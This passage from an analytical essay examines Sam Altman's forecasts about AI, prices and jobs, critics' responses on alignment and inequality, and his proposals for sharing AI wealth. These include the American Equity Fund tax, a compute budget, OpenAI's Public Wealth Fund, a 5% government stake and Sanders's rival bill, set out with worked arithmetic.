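He also suggested that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", which can be reconciled with his 2021 forecast of very rapid growth if prices fall faster than output grows. If a country produces three times as much and everything costs a tenth as much, total spending falls by 70% while real output triples. Economists adjust GDP for price changes for this reason, but debts and most taxes aren't adjusted, so such a large fall in spending would still cause trouble.

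By late May his view of jobs had changed. He told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that an experiment with his own messages helped persuade him. He had an AI answer them under the name "Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with people.

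In 2021, Altman expected machines to eventually do "almost everything." But in *Built for broad benefit*, posted in June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want," calling full automation unfulfilling and dangerous (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They still aim to have AI do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

His view of his own job also changed. In October 2025 he said he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first big company run by an AI chief executive. 新智元's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026) contrasts this with a July 2026 podcast, where he said people don't really want an AI in charge because they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions. In August he blamed the slow pace of change on habit. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*,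 he had expected the software business to be open to new competitors soon after GPT-4, but customers kept buying from the same companies. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) quotes him from the same interview as saying, "We've all been too ambitious on timelines."

The job figures mostly support his retreat so far. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). 新智元 cites a study of 155 million US job advertisements that found no sign of AI depressing hiring across the economy up to the end of 2025. Another study found that jobs grew about 10% faster at the companies spending most on AI than at similar companies that hadn't adopted it (凤凰网科技, *美国科技巨头态度突变*, 2026). This last finding is weaker evidence, because companies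 that are already growing can more easily afford AI.

Altman also had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when he spoke in May. According to 凤凰网科技, the economist David Autor suggested two reasons why technology executives had softened their tone. They may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing, and they may have realised that telling people your product will destroy the economy is bad business. Both could well be true of Altman.

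The good news about jobs is a problem for his price argument. If people keep their jobs because customers want a human, AI hasn't made that labour cheap. AI could instead help each worker do more, with demand growing enough to keep everyone employed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives radiology as an example. AI reads more and more of the scans, yet he says the number of radiology jobs has risen by about 20% over the past few years. Scans could become cheaper that way without anyone losing a job, but the price would still include a radiologist's pay, so it couldn't keep halving every two years.

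### What critics made of the essays

The most detailed criticism concerns safety. "The Gentle Singularity" proposes first solving the alignment problem, meaning reliably making AI pursue what people collectively want in the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it in any person, company or country. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Altman sets "solve alignment" as a goal but gives no method for it. He also finds the two steps contradictory, because users can't have much freedom to direct their own AIs if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants, and Altman leaves it to "society" to set the limits on that freedom.

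Altman said only that the best path "might be something like" this, and he has since added some detail. He and Pachocki want AI systems to help with alignment research, and an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. In November he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea", as EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* reports. These are better answers than the essay gave, but the contradiction remains. The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI was far from completing the first step while it was selling AI as widely as it could.

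Mowshowitz also disputes the assumption that things will go well by default. Altman writes that people can adapt to almost anything, and Mowshowitz replies that nobody adapts to decapitation. Past inventions were tools that left people as the most capable agents, so the history of new jobs replacing old ones may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. He points to chess, where a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone until the human no longer added anything. Altman's best reply is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people", and audiences still prefer to watch humans play chess. That preference protects work in which the human is part of what the customer is paying for, but it doesn't protect someone who processes insurance claims, and it wouldn't protect anyone if people lost control of AI.

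Mowshowitz also calls the essay close to "wish fulfillment", because it spends most of its length on benefits and covers the dangers only briefly. His complaint about proportion is fair, though Altman doesn't hide the downsides. He predicts that "some things will go really wrong", and warns in "The Intelligence Age" that it "will not be an entirely positive story". But he rarely says how bad the harms might be or who would suffer them.

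The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* objects to the promise in *Three Observations* that everyone will have unlimited genius to direct by 2035. It argues that political and economic institutions can hold back good ideas, and that people with more power can make better use of the same AI. Fast Company Middle East similarly expects AI to concentrate intelligence among those with the resources and skills to apply it. Altman had already conceded part of this, writing that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and may need new ideas. Cheap access would still help poor people, even if it did not make them rich.

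James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who favours faster growth, is more sympathetic to Altman's "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. But in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please, he notes that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer" and that neither economic data nor financial markets in mid-2025 pointed to a short timeline. Pethokoukis was right about the economy, as Altman admitted fourteen months later, although mathematical results from 2026 suggest that Altman was right about the technology.

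Others read the essays as pitches to investors or governments. Siegler wondered whether Altman had timed "The Intelligence Age" to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion, but thought it more likely that he was asking governments for help with infrastructure just before a United Nations meeting. The Decoder said "Three Observations", published soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had set off a fall in technology shares, could be seen as "a soothing pill for investors". The suspicion is reasonable, but price data support much of what Altman said about the falling cost of AI. His motive matters more for claims that rest only on his word, such as the claim that the value of intelligence grows super-exponentially.

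## Giving everyone a share: from the American Equity Fund to a public stake in OpenAI

Altman's plan for sharing the wealth from AI has shrunk. In 2021 he proposed a tax that would give the public 2.5% of every large American company each year, with no end date. In 2026 he was reportedly discussing a one-time transfer of 5% from the leading AI developers, a share the 2021 tax would have collected from them in two years.

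### How the American Equity Fund would work

The idea dates from November 2017, when Altman ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In *American Equity*, he proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars each and rise to a total of 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. He said little about who would pay. HackerNoon's reply, *Re*, argued that he could have tested the idea on OpenAI when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, but instead let the profits go to wealthy investors.

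"Moore's Law for Everything" proposes that companies above a certain valuation give the American Equity Fund 2.5% of their market value each year, most easily by issuing new shares. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Each year the fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18, to use as they liked.

A company with 1,000 shares would issue 25 new ones in the first year, and no cash would leave the business. The existing shareholders would pay, because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. A shareholder who never bought or sold would hold 78% of their original stake after ten years and half after 28.

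Altman proposed a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, so that voters couldn't keep awarding themselves more money. He would also bar people from selling or borrowing against future payments, since those who did would end up with nothing again. The rates would start low and reach 2.5% only when GDP was 50% higher than when the law passed. He noted that the last 50% had taken 13 years, which is true only if GDP isn't adjusted for inflation. On that measure, the US economy grew by well over a third between early 2021 and late 2025, much of it through higher prices, so inflation could trigger the full tax even without an AI boom.

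Altman objects to a tax on profits, the more familiar option, because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them offshore. He also wants people to feel like owners. At a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he compared giving someone $3,000 with giving them one Amazon share. If Amazon rose 25%, he said, the person with the cash would resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer, while the person with the share would be delighted. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, expected little difference in the short run, but he thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash, which could build up real savings over ten or twenty years.

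The land tax comes from the American economist Henry George, who argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that land gains most of its value from the society around it. A plot beside a new railway station becomes more valuable even if its owner does nothing. Unlike a tax on buildings, which discourages construction, a land tax can't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move land abroad. Altman accepts that the tax would push land prices down and sees this as a benefit because it would make land easier to buy.

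### What the fund would pay

Altman started with $50 trillion of US companies and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, though Altman gives the figure as about $13,500. Only $5,100 of this would arrive in dollars, from the land tax, and the other $8,500 would be in shares, which people would have to sell if they needed the money for rent.

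By 2026, listed US companies were worth roughly $70 trillion. There is no official running total for the value of private land, but if it has risen in line with house prices, by about a third, from Altman's figure of $30 trillion, it is now around $40 trillion. The number of adult citizens is still close to his figure of 250 million.

| | Altman's forecast for 2031 | Approximate 2026 values |
|---|---|---|
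| Companies | $100 trillion | $70 trillion |
| Private land | $60 trillion | $40 trillion |
| Yearly payment if values fall 15% | $13,600 | $9,350 |
| Part of that payment in dollars | $5,100 | $3,400 |
| Yearly payment if values fall by a third | $10,700 | $7,300 |

These sums are generous because they include tax from every company, although the plan exempts those below a threshold that Altman never set. They are also based on paying out everything the fund collects, which would leave nothing to replace the other taxes he hopes to abolish eventually.

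The 15% fall is the weakest number. An asset that brings in income *D* a year sells for *D*/*y*, where *y* is the return buyers demand minus the growth they expect. A yearly tax at rate *t* on the asset's value *V* leaves the owner with *D* − *tV*. The price becomes *V* = (*D* − *tV*)/*y*, or *V* = *D*/(*y* + *t*), which is *y*/(*y* + *t*) of the price before the tax.

At a 5% yield, an asset earning $5 a year is worth $100 before the tax and $66.67 after it, a fall of one third. At the lower price, the owner pays $1.67 a year in tax and keeps $3.33, which is still 5% of the price. For the value to fall by only 15%, the yield would have to be about 14%, meaning that investors would pay just seven times an asset's yearly income. Large US companies return about 3% of their value to shareholders each year in dividends and share buybacks. At that yield, values would fall by 45%, and Altman's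 $13,600 would shrink to about $8,700.

The formula probably overstates the damage somewhat, because households would spend part of their payments on shares and land. But Altman's remark that the loss would take only "a few years to recover" is misleading. If asset values double every decade, they would recover from a 15% fall in a little over two years and from a one-third fall in about six. Without the tax, though, they would have grown over those years too, so the people who owned the assets when the law passed would never get the difference back.

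Homeowners would notice the land tax first. Using the 2026 figures with a 15% fall, a couple whose house stands on $160,000 of land would owe $4,000 a year and receive $6,800 in cash plus their shares. A pensioner living alone on land worth $600,000 would owe $15,000 and receive $3,400 in cash and about $6,000 in shares. Many American pensioners are in that position, especially in California, and they could vote against the tax.

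### Valuation, avoidance and the law

At the 2022 seminar, Altman said his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad" and that people should take the technological ones more seriously. Gale loved the idea of making everyone an owner, but worried about how to run the tax and how much avoidance it would cause. If the state taxed only companies and land, he said, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht doesn't compound. He was willing to let some wealth escape in exchange for a tax that governments could collect, which was also why he preferred taxing companies to taxing rich people directly.

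Private companies are harder to value than listed ones, which have a market price. Altman would let private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue let the tax build up for a limited number of years and pay it in shares when they went public. Those that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash. That would be hard for OpenAI, which loses money. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, so one year's tax would be $21 billion.

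To stop companies moving abroad, Altman suggested a "simple test" based on how much of their revenue comes from America. When someone in the seminar audience asked how that would work for Alphabet, Google's parent, Altman replied that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped every country would eventually adopt the same rate, but admitted this was probably unrealistic. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Altman was more worried that companies would pay out money to shareholders instead of investing it, because growing more slowly would reduce their tax.

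Land needs valuing too, and sale prices usually include a building. Altman suggested that either federal assessors or the local officials who already set property taxes could value the land. If too many sales in an area were far above or below the official values, the government would revalue everything there. If separating land from buildings proved too hard, he would tax both at a lower rate. That would lose much of the advantage of George's land tax, because people would again pay more tax if they built.

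The essay doesn't mention the largest legal obstacle to its land tax. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. A state with half as much land value per person as another would therefore need twice the tax rate. The Sixteenth Amendment lifted this rule only for income taxes, so Altman would probably need a constitutional amendment to create the land tax as well as to cap it.

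The company tax is less certain. Brian Galle, who helped design California's proposed billionaire tax, told Fortune (2026) that the Supreme Court would probably not let governments tax people on gains from assets they haven't sold. A tax on companies might avoid that problem.

Altman predicted that the fund would be hugely popular and that politicians who embraced it early would benefit. That looked naive in 2021. By the summer of 2026, both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders were talking about giving the public a stake in AI, though neither proposed taxing land.

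### What people did with $1,000 a month

Altman also helped pay for an experiment on what people do with regular, unconditional payments. Starting in late 2020, OpenResearch, a non-profit that began inside Y Combinator, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and were randomly assigned to the two groups. The larger payment came to $12,000 a year, close to the amount promised under the American Equity Fund.

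In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, which offset roughly an eighth of the extra money. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. Recipients didn't find better jobs, and there was no significant increase in education overall, though younger people may have studied more.

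Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the control group, with some of the largest increases in food, rent and transport. In a companion paper on health, Miller and colleagues found large improvements in stress and food security that faded after the first year. Recipients used more medical care, but their physical health didn't measurably improve.

The money made people better off, and the fear that they would stop working looks exaggerated. But the results give little support to Altman's hope that payments would free people to retrain or start companies. The trial also can't show what would happen if everyone received the money permanently, or if AI had taken the recipients' jobs.

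At the seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind said that people feel solidarity partly because they see each other contributing, and that a guaranteed income could weaken this solidarity. Altman agreed that income was "only half the solution" and hoped that people would find meaning in making art and games and in helping to decide which values AI should follow.

### From shares to a "compute budget"

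In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, Altman wondered whether universal basic compute might suit the future better than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, resell or donate to causes such as cancer research. "Three Observations" raised the idea again in 2025, this time as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, and called it strange-sounding. In September 2025, Altman wrote that society might eventually consider access to AI a fundamental human right.

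A compute budget would protect people from being priced out of AI, and unlike the American Equity Fund it would reach beyond the United States. But if the budget were a fixed number of tokens at a fixed level of AI, and prices fell tenfold a year, $1,000 worth of tokens would be worth $10 after two years. A fixed share of the world's compute would hold its value better, but someone would have to make data centre owners hand it over. People who needed rent money would sell their budgets anyway, and could do more with cash. If they weren't allowed to sell, the budget would be a voucher for the products of companies like Altman's.

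### The Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea of shared ownership on 6 April 2026. Its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. People would not need to own shares already, which matters because the richest 10% of Americans hold 93% of them, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

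The paper gives no tax rate, fund size or source of money, although Altman had published a rate and a dollar figure five years earlier. It says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to "best seed the Fund". It does suggest higher taxes on capital gains for top earners, as The Decoder reported. Gardels, who welcomed the paper as bolder than anything from politicians, supplied the missing rate by using Altman's own 2.5% tax. Other critics saw the whole paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", as the headline of a story by Goldman (2026) put it.

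Futurism objected that OpenAI wanted to tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts when it could have called for more unemployment insurance or a basic income. Payments that depend on share prices would shrink in a crash, just as people were losing their jobs. The objection is weaker for job losses caused by AI, because a fund that owns the companies replacing workers should do well when they replace a lot of them. The fund would then be a kind of insurance, but only if those companies keep the gains as profit.

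### Five per cent or half

On 1 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wants every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join. Altman had first pitched a government stake in early 2025, but the talks were still at an early stage. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

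At a valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, or about $170 per adult. Each $1 trillion of OpenAI's value would fund a one-time payment of about $200 per adult. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, that $200 would produce $8 a year. By comparison, Alaska's fund holds more than $100,000 per resident.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a share ten times as large. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. An independent commission would manage the resulting sovereign wealth fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that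 the public must be able to slow it down. The plan is as much about control as money, since the shares would carry votes.

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and promises every American about $1,000 a year. That would cost roughly $340 billion annually, or 5% of the fund. OpenAI has no profits to pay out as dividends, so the fund would need large payouts from other companies or would have to sell shares, and selling would gradually give up the control Sanders wants. His figure implies that the companies involved are worth $14 trillion in total. Altman's 5% of the same companies would be worth $700 billion, or $2,800 per adult. That could pay each adult about $112 a year, so both plans fall far short of replacing a wage.

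The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warned that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation. The companies would also have to issue new shares to pay the tax, which would heavily dilute the stakes of existing investors, including pension funds. Mollenkamp thought the bill was unlikely to become law under Republican control.

A small stake without votes avoids most of these problems, but it still gives the government a reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Less than a week before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that officials would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a PR stunt or a bid for political favour. One AI governance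 adviser's alternative was "JUST. TAX. THEM." Taxing profits would also give the government some interest in the companies' success, but a weaker one, since a single decision about a model can move a share price overnight.

Supporters can point to Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400%. That shows the state can make money on shares, but American households haven't received a cheque for it. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Stanford likewise objects that the AI proposals all leave the equity with the government. However, OpenAI's talks touched on putting shares into Trump accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, which would at least give some families shares of their own.

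A stake in AI developers also fits badly with Altman's slogan. If intelligence becomes almost free because many companies compete to sell it, those companies may earn so little that a 5% stake in them isn't worth much. The gains would go to customers, businesses that use AI well and landowners. Someone at the 2022 seminar asked whether a fully automated company could charge for its products, and Altman answered that people would still pay for status, exclusivity and good engineering. Perhaps they will, but his 2021 plan handled the problem better by taxing all large companies and land, so that the public would gain wherever the money ended up.

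No agreement on a stake had become public by early December 2026. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its stock market listing until 2027, while Altman held out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Until the company lists, the value of a 5% stake will remain uncertain. In August, OpenAI awarded $1 million in grants, plus credits for using its models, to 14 outside projects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says these projects include a Tax Foundation study of how to tax an AI economy and a European comparison of ways to spread ownership, including social wealth funds. Their results are due in 2027.
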